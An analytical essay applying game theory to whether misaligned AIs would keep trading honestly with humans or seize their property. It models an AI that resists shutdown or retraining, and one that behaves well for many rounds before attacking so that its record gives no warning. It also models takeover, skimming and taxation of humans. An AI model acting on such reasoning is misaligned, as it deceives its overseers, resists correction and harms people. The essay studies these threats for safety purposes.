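# Would AIs keep dealing honestly with humans once human trade is worth little?

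## What a reputation for honest dealing is worth

A party has a reputation for honest dealing when others expect, from its record, that it will keep its bargains. Economists treat this reputation as an asset. A shopkeeper who short-changes a customer gains a little money today but risks losing that customer's business for years, and perhaps the business of everyone the customer talks to. So even a shopkeeper who cares nothing for the customer can have a selfish reason to give the correct change. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when that reason is strong enough to keep the shopkeeper honest.

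The same reasoning appears in the debate about advanced AI. Many researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers or users want it to have. Nobody should count on such a system to treat people fairly out of goodwill. Some authors think it might still treat them fairly for the shopkeeper's reason, as long as people have something it wants to go on buying. But AIs may come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people can, and they would then have less and less future business to lose. We can partly calculate how far that business can fall before cheating becomes more profitable than honesty, starting with a single sale.

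### One sale

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that trade could keep the peace between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with a buyer and a seller who have no court to turn to. The buyer can pay or keep the money, and the seller can deliver or keep the goods. Their payoffs, with the buyer's first in each pair, look like this:

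| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer keeps the money | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller is going to deliver, the buyer gets 5 by keeping the money and 3 by paying. If the seller isn't going to deliver, the buyer gets 1 by keeping the money and 0 by paying. Either way the buyer does better by not paying, and by the same reasoning the seller does better by not delivering. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cheating is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing course alone. Salib and Goldstein add that rational parties would foresee this and not bother to negotiate, so the sale never happens and the parties miss out on 4 units of value.

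A court can remove the incentive to cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's version with enforceable contracts, the victim of a breach sues, and each side ends up with 2 after damages and legal costs. That is less than the 3 from dealing honestly, so honesty is the better choice even in a single sale. But courts are expensive, and they can't help against anyone outside their reach. Repeated dealing can provide some of the same incentive without them.

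### The same sale, month after month

Suppose the two parties face this sale every month, with no end date. This is a repeated game, so how a party acts in one sale can affect how the other treats it in later sales.

Economists compare a gain today with later gains using the discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that is the value now of one unit gained a round later. With δ = 0.9 and monthly rounds, a unit next month is worth 0.9 today, and a unit the month after is worth 0.81. A patient player has a δ near 1, but the risk that trade will end also lowers δ. If there is a one-in-ten chance each month that the other party will vanish, next month's trade is worth a tenth less for that reason alone. A payoff of c in every round forever, starting now, is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which sums to c/(1−δ).

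Now give both parties a simple rule: deal honestly until the other side cheats, then never deal with them again. This is the grim trigger strategy, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* describes as punishment forever after a single deviation. A party that stays honest gets 3 every round. A party that cheats gets 5 once and then, with trade over, 1 in every round that follows. Honesty pays when

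3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which holds when δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6. At δ = 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so an impatient trader cheats.

The same condition can be written in terms of the gain from trade, which is what a party gets from an exchange beyond what it would have had without it, here 3 − 1 = 2 a round. The value of future trade is the discounted sum of the gains a party expects from all later exchanges, here 2δ/(1−δ). Cheating yields 5 today instead of 3, an extra 2. A selfish party stays honest when the value of future trade is at least as large as that extra. In general, if cheating yields S once, honest trade yields T a round and no trade yields s a round, the condition is δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

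The worry about AI is that trade with humans may become worth little to it. If the payoff from honest trade falls from 3 to 1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.875. At a payoff of 1.1, the threshold is 0.975. At 1, trade adds nothing, and no amount of patience makes honesty the better choice.

The example also assumes the harshest punishment available, a permanent refusal to trade. Under a gentler rule, tit for tat, each party copies what the other did last time, so a cheat can get back into trade by putting up with one bad round. With these payoffs, tit for tat deters cheating only if δ is at least 2/3. Under the harsh rule, the victim also loses 2 a round after a breach, so both sides have a reason to resume trading. The threat is therefore weaker against a cheat who expects to be forgiven.

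### What repetition permits

The general result behind the example is the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) became a standard treatment of it. Every player has a floor, which is roughly the payoff it can secure even if all the other players try to keep that payoff as low as possible. The floor in the sale above is 1. If the players are patient enough, an infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for practically any outcome that leaves every player above its floor.

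*A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, from an online course by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents a simpler version of the folk theorem that can be proved with grim trigger alone. The players follow any pattern of play that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and if anyone lapses, they all switch to that equilibrium for good. Sufficiently patient players then have no reason to lapse. The threat is believable because once everyone expects cheating, nobody gains by being the only honest one.

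Honest trade in every round is only one of many equilibrium outcomes the theorem allows, and some of the others are ugly (Rasmusen 1992). If a buyer always pays and a seller delivers two times out of three, the buyer averages 2 a round and the seller about 3.7. Both are above the floor of 1, so two patient parties could keep to this arrangement indefinitely, even though the buyer knows that every third payment buys nothing. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* point out that cheating in every round, whatever has happened before, is also an equilibrium.

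So a δ above 1/2 makes honesty possible in the example but doesn't guarantee it. What the parties do depends on what they expect of each other, and those expectations can come from custom, past dealings or law. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs the legal right to make contracts could signal that humans intend to cooperate.

All of this requires that nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose both parties know that the tenth sale is their last. Neither has any later trade to lose, so both cheat in that round. Since both will cheat in round ten anyway, honesty in round nine gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Working out what rational players will do by starting from the last round and moving back to the first is called backward induction. Its conclusion here is fragile. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that a long but finite game can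 come close to the full range of folk-theorem outcomes if the players are slightly unsure about one another's payoffs.

### Who does the punishing

In the example, only the cheated party punishes the cheater, by refusing to trade with it again. That works only if the cheated party's business is worth something. A tourist who will never come back to a shop, for instance, has no future business to withhold.

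Third-party punishment, a loss that parties other than the victim impose on a cheater, can deter cheating that the victim can't deter alone. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcast host Daniel Filan argued that suing often costs more than the purchase was worth, and that companies behave partly because a customer who paid for a flight and never got it can tell everyone online. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in the ordinary economy but thought that it builds on law. Without courts, he said, reputation supports mostly small dealings in tight communities where the same people keep meeting, and a complex economy among strangers becomes harder to build.

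A reputation's effect on honesty depends on how likely news of cheating is to spread. Suppose instead that the seller meets a new customer every round, and each customer pays in advance and never returns. A cheated customer then can't punish the seller. But if every later customer hears of the cheating and refuses to buy, the seller faces the same trade-off as before and stays honest when δ is at least 1/2. If the news has only a one-in-four chance of getting out, the expected loss from cheating is a quarter as large and the threshold rises to 0.8.

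The damage to a cheater's reputation also depends on what third parties conclude. Other customers who hear about the tourist might decide that the shopkeeper is a crook, but they might equally decide that the shopkeeper cheats only tourists, and go on shopping there. The difference could matter a great deal for people who have little to sell to an AI, since they would be relying on others to punish it for cheating them.

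### Cheating and expropriation

Cheating means breaking one bargain, as when a wholesaler takes a farmer's crate of apples and doesn't pay. Expropriation means taking the other party's property outright, as when an army seizes the orchard, and it usually ends trade with that party.

A cheat can gain no more than the bargain is worth, and wary people can keep their bargains small. Expropriation can gain whatever the victim owns, less the cost of taking it, and that amount doesn't shrink just because the victim's labor has lost its value. Expropriation can also remove whoever would punish it. Salib and Goldstein note that a court could enforce a contract in which an AI invents a vaccine in return for computing power, but it could not enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave no court and nobody to sue.

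Good conduct of one kind is therefore only limited evidence of the other. An AI might be scrupulously honest in small bargains for years because each one is worth repeating, and still seize everything if it got the chance. An AI that never seizes anything might still be slightly dishonest in every deal.

### The dispute over AIs

Whether people will have anything to sell depends on the distinction in trade theory between absolute and comparative advantage. A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it can do the task with fewer resources than another party. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who could prepare her own return in half an hour has this advantage over an accountant who needs an hour.

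A party has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative it gives up, is lower than the other party's. It can have this advantage even if it is worse at the task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour would give up $500 of client work to do her own tax return, so she does better to hire an accountant for $300.

Salib and Goldstein rest much of their hope on comparative advantage. AIs that beat people at everything might still hire them, and so have more to gain from trade than from attack. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), assumes a far more powerful AI and finds four things that restrain it: human sanctions, rival AIs to which people could flee, its own stake in what people produce, and people's ability to produce little until it pays in advance. A restrained AI isn't always dealing honestly,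 however. In two of these cases it doesn't trade at all but takes a share small enough to keep people producing. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that even if human labor were worth nothing, AIs would leave human property alone because each of them would fear being the next to lose its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect such reasons to fail in the case that matters most. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, they agree that keeping promises is useful among parties who will deal with each other repeatedly. But they argue that people would have no way to punish a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, for breaking its word, and couldn't tell beforehand which young AI would still honor a bargain once it had grown that powerful. They accept that weaker AIs may well keep their deals, but argue that a weaker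 AI's promise need not bind the stronger one it becomes.

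## Formal models in which an AI gains by leaving humans able to trade

Two models express the hopeful side of this dispute in numbers. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans and AIs of comparable strength, each able to attack the other or trade with it. Thompson lets the AI grow stronger than any government. The AI has no goodwill in either model. Both models also hold the value of human output to the AI constant, so they show how far self-interest can motivate the AI to keep trading with people while they still have something to sell.

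### Attack or leave alone

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that people can't easily switch off but that can't be sure of winning a fight with them. Under today's law it would be somebody's property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. Shutdown and retraining would both make the AI fail at its own goal, so it has a reason to resist. Half measures are also dangerous for both sides. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from everybody else, and people who disabled an AI only for a while could expect it to come back.

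The model reduces all this to one choice. "Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining the AI counts as a human attack. The humans' payoff comes first in each pair:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Peace produces a total of 6,000. If one side attacks, 1,000 of that is destroyed and the attacker gets the rest. If both attack, the war destroys 4,000. Attacking always yields more than ignoring the other side, by 1,000 if the other side attacks and by 2,000 if it doesn't. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as the unenforced sale, with much higher stakes.

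Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. A legal right not to be deleted helps only under some payoffs. Suppose humans make the AI work almost entirely for them but promise to keep it running, and that this gives the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI prefers that to a war worth 1,000, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone for 3,000. If the payoff for attacking alone falls from 5,000 to 3,999, only 3,999 is left to divide. That isn't enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so the arrangement fails. Even when the payoffs allow it, the AI might not believe the promise, because everything humans concede comes out of their own share, whereas trade adds to the total.

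### 1,667 rounds of trade

Salib and Goldstein therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. In every round each side can still attack, but it can also make a small bargain that the courts will enforce. As in the enforceable sale, each side gets 3 from honest trade and only 2 from a breach. An attack ends the game and leaves a lone attacker with a total of 5,000, however much it had earned from trade. Each side's total from honest trade first exceeds that after 1,667 rounds, when it reaches 5,001.

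Here, courts keep the AI from cheating, while the value of future trade keeps it from attacking.

In a three-round game in an appendix to the article, trade survives only because an attacker is assumed to forfeit its earlier gains. Honest trade adds 4 a round, a lone attack pays 10 and mutual attack pays 2 each. Three honest rounds bring 12, which beats 10, so trade survives even though both sides know which round is the last. If an attacker instead keeps the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking alone in the third brings it 18. Both sides would then attack in round three and finish with 10. Foreseeing that, each would do better to attack alone in round two for a total of 14, and the same backward induction moves the attack to round one. An AI that attacked after years of buying chips would normally still have them, so the forfeiture assumption would normally not hold.

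The article's main game has no fixed end. In the interview with Filan, Salib agreed that if both sides could see a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now.

### What discounting does to the result

Counting to 1,667 treats a gain in the last of those rounds as equal to a gain today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that they leave out discounting and that including it would in general only mean more rounds before trade wins. That is true only of an extraordinarily patient AI. At a discount factor of δ, trade forever is worth 3/(1−δ), and no number of rounds can take the sum past that ceiling. For trade to beat an attack,

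3/(1−δ) > 5,000, so 1−δ < 0.0006, and δ > 0.9994.

| δ | Most that trade can ever be worth | Rounds until trade passes 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 1 | no limit | 1,667 |

In the monthly sale, a δ of 0.5 was enough for honesty. An AI with a δ of 0.99 would be far more patient than that, yet it would value an eternity of this trade at only 300. Even after 1,667 honest rounds, it would face the same choice as on the first day, between 5,000 for attacking and 300 for continuing to trade.

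How demanding 0.9994 is depends on how long a round lasts. If the parties trade once a year, the AI must discount the future by less than 0.06% a year. If they trade every day, it only needs to value a gain a year away at about 80% of the same gain today, and plenty of ordinary investors are more patient than that. The prize for attacking equals 1,667 years of trade in the yearly version and about four and a half years in the daily one. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so they may be thinking of something closer to the daily version. But they describe their numbers as schematic, and the result depends heavily on the ratio between the prize and the gains from one round of trade.

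I would be easy to conclude that a patient enough AI is a safe one.

That holds only if the prize for attacking is a one-time gain. Mines, power stations and chip factories keep producing after someone seizes them. If the AI's conquests would bring it *a* in every later round, an attack is worth about *a*/(1−δ) and trade is worth 3/(1−δ). The discount factor δ then drops out of the comparison, and the AI attacks whenever *a* exceeds 3 by enough to make up for its losses in the fight. Salib and Goldstein fix the prize at 5,000 for every δ, which leaves out this possibility.

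### When patience favors a takeover

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, builds a model around a permanent income of this kind. An AI under human control earns r a round, but in every round there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It can instead take over, which always succeeds, costs C once, and lets it earn r in every later round with no risk of shutdown. Staying under control is worth

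r/(1−δ(1−p)),

so the risk of shutdown acts like extra impatience, with δ(1−p) in the place of δ. Taking over is worth δr/(1−δ) − C.

With δ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown each round, staying is worth about 50 rounds of income and taking over is worth 99, less the cost. The AI takes over unless doing so costs more than about 49 rounds of income. For a less patient AI, with δ = 0.9 and the same shutdown risk, staying is worth about 9.2 rounds and taking over at most 9, so it stays even if a takeover costs nothing.

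Saklakov assumes, however, that the AI earns just as much after the takeover as before, so people contribute nothing to its income. Suppose instead that part of the income comes from trade with people and disappears when the AI takes over. Trade can then restrain a patient AI that is at risk of shutdown, but only if it supplies a large share of the AI's income. With the same 1% risk and a free takeover, that share would have to be about 49% at δ = 0.99 and about 91% at δ = 0.999.

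Removing the fear works better, because if p is zero, staying is worth one round of income more than even a free takeover, and the AI has no reason to rebel. Legal rights might therefore do more good by making shutdown unlikely than by making trade possible. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes roughly this view. It describes humanity's ability to turn an AI off as the main reason for a takeover, and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their computing resources and their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It argues that an AI with these rights would stay loyal partly because the same law would protect it from other AIs.

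But people who can't tell what an AI wants may be very reluctant to give up the off switch. Saklakov also finds that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over, and both sides know it, no peace is stable, and either the AI attacks or people shut it down first.

### Why reputation isn't enough for Salib and Goldstein

The two-player game gives little reason to want courts. The monthly sale needed no court once δ reached 0.5. Peace in Salib and Goldstein's game needs a δ above 0.9994, so an AI patient enough to keep the peace would also have ample reason to keep its bargains. Their case for contracts depends on humans being billions of separate people, which the game leaves out.

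*Order Without Law*, by the law professor Robert Ellickson, supports Salib's point that reputation works best in tight communities. Ellickson argued that neighbors in such communities settle disputes with little help from the law. Salib and Goldstein expect an economy with advanced AIs to be nothing like that. In the interview with Filan, Salib gave the example of someone in Houston who pays $6,000 for a home backup battery from an independent merchant on Amazon. The buyer takes some comfort from the merchant's ratings, and also from being able to sue if the battery never comes.

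Reputation is also of little use to a party that can't keep what it earns. Under present law, an AI's owner can take the proceeds of its bargains, forbid it to bargain, or delete it for refusing to hand the proceeds over. Salib asked listeners to imagine Apple in that position, unable to enforce a large contract or to complain when whoever has the passwords empties its bank accounts. This is why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have property rights and the right to sue for injuries, along with contract rights.

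I find no weakness in the point about confiscation,

 and it concerns human honesty as much as the AI's. If people can seize an AI's earnings at will, future trade with them is worth little to it, however much they produce. Rights would also give the AI something to lose, so that a court could impose a small penalty for a small breach and a large one for a large breach. All of this lasts only as long as the AI can't ignore the court.

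### Why mutual attack remains possible

Even when long-run trade is worth more than 5,000, peace isn't guaranteed. A side that expects an attack will attack too, because it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. This is a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, and both peace and war are equilibria.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the usual tests for choosing between equilibria favor peace. One of those tests, risk dominance, picks out the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do, and here the answer depends on how valuable trade is. Let V be the value of long-run trade and q the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better bet when

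qV ≥ 5,000q + 1,000(1−q), or q ≥ 1,000/(V−4,000).

If V is 5,001, a side needs to be 99.9% sure the other will trade before it does so itself. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%. So when trade is worth only slightly more than attack, trading is by far the riskier choice. Without discounting, peace passes the test only if the sides expect more than 2,000 rounds of trade, rather than 1,667.

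Filan pressed Salib on this with a Cold War argument that he attributed, from memory, to the mathematician John von Neumann. The argument was that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do it today. Trade could even help an AI prepare an attack. Someone might send it chips in return for medical treatment, and it might use them to get better at war before treating anybody. Salib thought people should be "medium worried". He pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military obstacles, but it buys Guatemalan coffee because trade is cheaper than conquest.

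The comparison is less reassuring if one side is quickly growing stronger. People who expect an AI to be able to crush them in five years have their best chance of winning now. The AI can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. For instance, an AI could lose its rights for improving its own abilities without human oversight, or for buying weapons or political influence. They would also grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could dominate a weak AI and keep everything it produces, so giving that up would show their good faith more convincingly than a promise.

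*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also uses an assurance game. It finds present conditions poor for cooperation because even developers can't see what an AI is trying to achieve, AIs have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare, and AIs have no recourse against humans who cheat. Contract rights would give AIs that recourse, but they would do much less to show people what an AI wants, and uncertainty about what AIs want is a large part of humans' reason to strike first.

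War also destroys resources, which favors peace even without trade. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. The terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5% of resources, it could expect about 90% from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but people could get at most a tenth of the total.

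### An AI that people can still punish

Thompson begins with an AI in a weaker position and then removes people's defenses one at a time. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can leave the theft unpunished or pay to punish the AI, for example with a fine or a limit on its computing power. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft.

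People have the last move, and they punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than they would lose to the theft, so the AI steals only when the theft is too small to be worth punishing. Suppose people lose 15 by punishing. The AI buys the zinc if stealing it would make people lose 100, but steals it if they would lose only 10. Thompson compares this to the way societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. If people expected to deal with the AI again, they might punish small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones, but this game has only one round.

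### Taking less in order to take more later

Now suppose that no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control neighboring territories. People can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. In each round the local AI can pay for the zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people leave for good.

Let S be what the AI gets from stealing everything once, T what it gets in a round of skimming, s what it gets in each round after people have left, and E what it gets from paying. Thompson ranks these S > T > s > E. Skimming forever is worth T/(1−δ). Stealing everything is worth S now and s in each later round, or S + δs/(1−δ). The AI skims when

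T/(1−δ) ≥ S + δs/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side of the condition is the extra the AI gets today by taking everything, and the left side is what it loses next round by having driven people away. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and stealing everything is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing everything is worth 110.

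Being able to leave protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If the rivals are just as greedy, or agree among themselves to take the same share, people gain nothing by moving.

Thompson then considers a single dominant AI with no rivals, which leaves people trapped. The AI still has a reason for restraint, which Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who expects to take a share of his subjects' output for years does better if they produce a lot, and people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more. So the AI taxes them instead of taking everything. The condition is again δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where T is now the tax. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough to meet it, since it can have backups and no natural lifespan.

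The same formula gives the threshold in Salib and Goldstein's game. With S = 5,000, T = 3 and s = 0, δ must be at least 0.9994. Thompson's condition is much easier to meet in the example above because the AI gains only two and a half rounds' worth of tax by stealing everything. That figure may be reasonable if the AI steals only the zinc people have on hand. If it also seized the mines, the land and the power stations, S would be much larger.

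The size of S also determines how confident the AI must be of keeping its position. If the risk of losing that position is its only reason to discount the future, an AI that needs a δ of 0.67 can tolerate almost a one-in-three chance of losing it each round, while one that needs 0.9994 can tolerate a chance of only 6 in 10,000. An AI that expects a rival or a newer model to replace it soon will discount the future heavily even if it has backups.

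### Restraint without honest dealing

The AI never trades in the flight game or the tax game because paying for zinc is always its worst option. The formula looks just like the condition for honest trade in the monthly sale, but T is now the payoff from taking things without paying, rather than from keeping a bargain. A patient AI in these games leaves people enough to go on working, but it makes no bargains with them that it could keep or break.

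Thompson acknowledges that this could be grim. Taxation here is a kind of theft, and the same logic applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where they increased the value of the slaves' work. By that logic, the owner would have no reason to provide them for people too old or ill to repay the cost.

Still, Thompson's model has no trade because of how Thompson ranks the payoffs. Paying people could be more profitable than taxing them if they worked much harder for pay. Suppose taxation brings the AI 40 a round, while paid workers would supply zinc worth 100 in return for goods that cost the AI 30. Trade would then bring it 70. An advanced AI might be able to pay very cheaply, for instance with a medical discovery that costs almost nothing to copy. Thompson allows for something similar when discussing rulers who bind themselves to a promise, such as a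 fixed tax schedule or a cap on their share, so that their subjects will invest more.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future takings to protect. If people make a large surplus of zinc, the AI will steal it, so they make only enough for themselves. They don't need to organize a strike, since nobody has a reason to produce a surplus they expect to lose.

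The AI can now steal the little there is, ignore people and get its zinc elsewhere, or pay them today for zinc that they will make later. Stealing is the worst of these, because it takes effort and yields almost nothing. Let I be the value to the AI of ignoring people, E the value of the trade, and β the discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance when

βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E.

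Thompson adapts the game from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits and producers in precolonial Africa. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI will take what it can to recover the debt. If the trade is worth 50, β must be at least 0.6 when ignoring people is worth 30, and at least 0.9 when ignoring them is worth 45.

In this game, the AI is too strong for people to punish, yet it trades with them rather than robbing them. But the AI pays first, so it never has to keep a promise. The people then owe it something, which it can collect by force. So even this game doesn't show an AI staying honest to protect its reputation.

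The arrangement has other limits. It protects only goods that don't exist yet, so an AI could still take the ore and the land. People would also need payment that the AI couldn't take back. A formula for a medicine would do, but access to a computer system that the AI controls might not. The game also assumes that the AI can't force people to work. An AI strong enough to take whatever it likes could presumably threaten people until they produced a surplus, and their ability to withhold it would then be worth much less.

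### What people must have to offer

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. But the formulas show that it could also happen with a very patient AI. If s is at least as large as T, the AI gets at least as much in later rounds after stealing everything as it would by taxing people, so it will steal at any δ below 1. If I is larger than E, it never pays in advance. In each case people are safe only while the AI does better with their work than without it.

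Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument has the same limit. If people had nothing to offer, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize what they own. Humans and AIs could trade for a while by exchanging resources that one side values more than the other, but after those exchanges, peace would depend on human labor still being valuable. Salib and Goldstein think it could stay valuable for a long time, perhaps for jobs such as maintaining an AI's servers.

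Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might pay it to pollute less, as a town might pay a factory, but only if they still had something the AI wanted.

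## What happens to honesty when the value of trade keeps falling

In the models of Salib and Goldstein and of Thompson, trade with people never loses its value to an AI. Critics expect that value to fall as machines take over one kind of work after another. As it falls, an AI can still have good reason to stay honest in its sales, even as they shrink to almost nothing, but it has less and less reason not to seize people's property.

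### Honesty in a shrinking sale

In the monthly sale, each side gets 3 from honest trade, 5 from cheating an honest partner and 1 once trade has broken down. Suppose that all of these payoffs shrink by a share g each month. If g is 1%, honest trade brings 3 this month, 2.97 next month and about 2.94 the month after. Each month of waiting now multiplies a payoff by δ(1−g) instead of δ, so decline works exactly like extra impatience. Honest trade pays when

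δ(1−g) ≥ 1/2.

An AI with δ = 0.9 would stay honest even if the sale lost 44% of its value every month, and one with δ = 0.6 would stay honest at a loss of nearly 17% a month. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the sale. After 500 months of 1% decline, a $1,000 sale is worth about $7, but the reward for cheating has shrunk by the same proportion, so an AI that wouldn't cheat at the start still wouldn't.

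That holds only if the reward for cheating shrinks along with the trade. In an ordinary sale it does, since a seller who doesn't deliver can keep no more than the price. But people might also entrust an AI with something worth more than the deal. Suppose that every month they leave a deposit worth 2 to the AI, while its gain from trade starts at 2 and falls by 1% a month. At δ = 0.9, the value of future trade is about 16 at first. After 210 months it has fallen below 2, and the AI does better by keeping the deposit.

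People who can do this calculation won't leave a deposit in month 210. That means the AI has no future trade to lose in month 209, so it would keep that month's deposit too, and people won't leave one then either. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the parties never trade at all.

People could avoid this by cutting the deposit in step with the value of trade. The problem also disappears if the value of trade settles at a high enough level. If the gain stops falling at 0.25 a month, future trade is always worth at least 2.25 to the AI, which is more than the deposit. The AI would then not keep the deposit in any month, so backward induction has no month to start from.

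### A prize that doesn't shrink

Land, mines and power stations don't lose their value because their owners' work has. The prize of 5,000 in Salib and Goldstein's game could therefore stay the same while the gain from trade, 3 a round at first, declines. If that gain falls by 1% a round, all the trade there will ever be adds up to only

3/0.01 = 300.

No number of rounds can then match the prize. For the total to pass 5,000, the decline must be slower than 0.06% a round. If the parties trade once a year, the value of human work can fall by less than 0.06% a year. If they trade every day, it can fall by about 20% a year, halving roughly every three years. These limits assume the AI doesn't discount the future. If it does, the decline and the discounting together must come to less than 0.06% a round.

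### When a patient AI would strike

An AI doesn't have to choose between attacking now and trading forever. It can trade now and attack later. Let G be its gain from trade this round and P the prize. Attacking now brings P, and trading for one more round before attacking brings G + δP. The AI therefore waits as long as

G ≥ (1−δ)P.

The right side is like the interest the AI gives up each round by not taking the prize. With P = 5,000 and δ = 0.999, it is 5. If the gain from trade starts at 10 and falls by 0.05% a round, it drops below 5 after 1,386 rounds, and the AI then attacks.

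| Plan | Value to the AI at the start |
|---|---|
| Attack at once | 5,000 |
| Trade forever | 6,669 |
| Trade for 1,386 rounds, then attack | 7,085 |

This AI's best plan is to behave well for 1,386 rounds and then attack, although a simple comparison of the first two plans would suggest that it is safe. People would see no warning in its record. By about round 576, the remaining trade is worth less than 5,000, but the AI waits another 800 rounds because the prize will still be there.

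A more patient AI waits longer before attacking, because it attacks only when its gain from trade falls below the interest on the prize. At δ = 0.9999, that interest is only 0.5 a round, and the AI waits almost 6,000 rounds. At δ = 0.99, it is 50, and the AI attacks immediately. A slower decline in the gain also delays the attack, but a gain that is heading for zero will eventually drop below the threshold. If the gain levels off instead, the outcome depends on where it settles. At δ = 0.999, the threshold is about 5, so the AI never attacks if the gain levels off at 6 but does if it levels off at 4.

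If the prize is instead an income of 5 a round, the AI attacks once trade brings in less than that, however patient it is.

A long delay could be good or bad for people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that giving AIs rights could increase the danger if it delayed a conflict but made it more harmful to humans. An AI could buy a lot of chips in 1,386 rounds. But people could use the time to make an attack less rewarding, for example by building a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. If that reduced the prize from 5,000 to 2,000, the AI in this example would wait about 3,200 rounds.

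### The same limit in Thompson's model

Thompson's all-powerful AI prefers taxing people to taking everything when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where S is the one-time haul, T the tax per round and s what it gets in each round after the haul. Dividing both sides by S − s gives the least patience that will do:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100 and s = 10, a lower tax changes the threshold like this:

| Tax per round (T) | Lowest δ at which the AI prefers taxation |
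|---|---|
| 40 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.889 |
| 11 | 0.989 |
| 10.1 | 0.9989 |
| 10 | none below 1 |

The AI gains T − s each round by leaving people a reason to work. As machines take over that work, the difference between what the AI gets from willing workers and what it could get from people who have given up shrinks, so T falls toward s and the required δ approaches 1.

If an AI has a 1% chance each round of losing its position, its δ can't be above 0.99, even if it has backups. It would stop taxing and take everything once the tax fell below 10.9.

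The condition can also be used to work out when the AI would take everything. Solved for T, it becomes T ≥ (1−δ)S + δs, and the threshold on the right is 19 at δ = 0.9. If the tax starts at 40 and falls by 1% a round while S and s stay the same, the AI takes everything after 75 rounds. If S, T and s all shrank at the same rate, the ratio of T to the threshold would stay the same, and the AI would have no reason to change its behavior. So the outcome depends on whether people's accumulated property loses value along with their work.

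### A known last round

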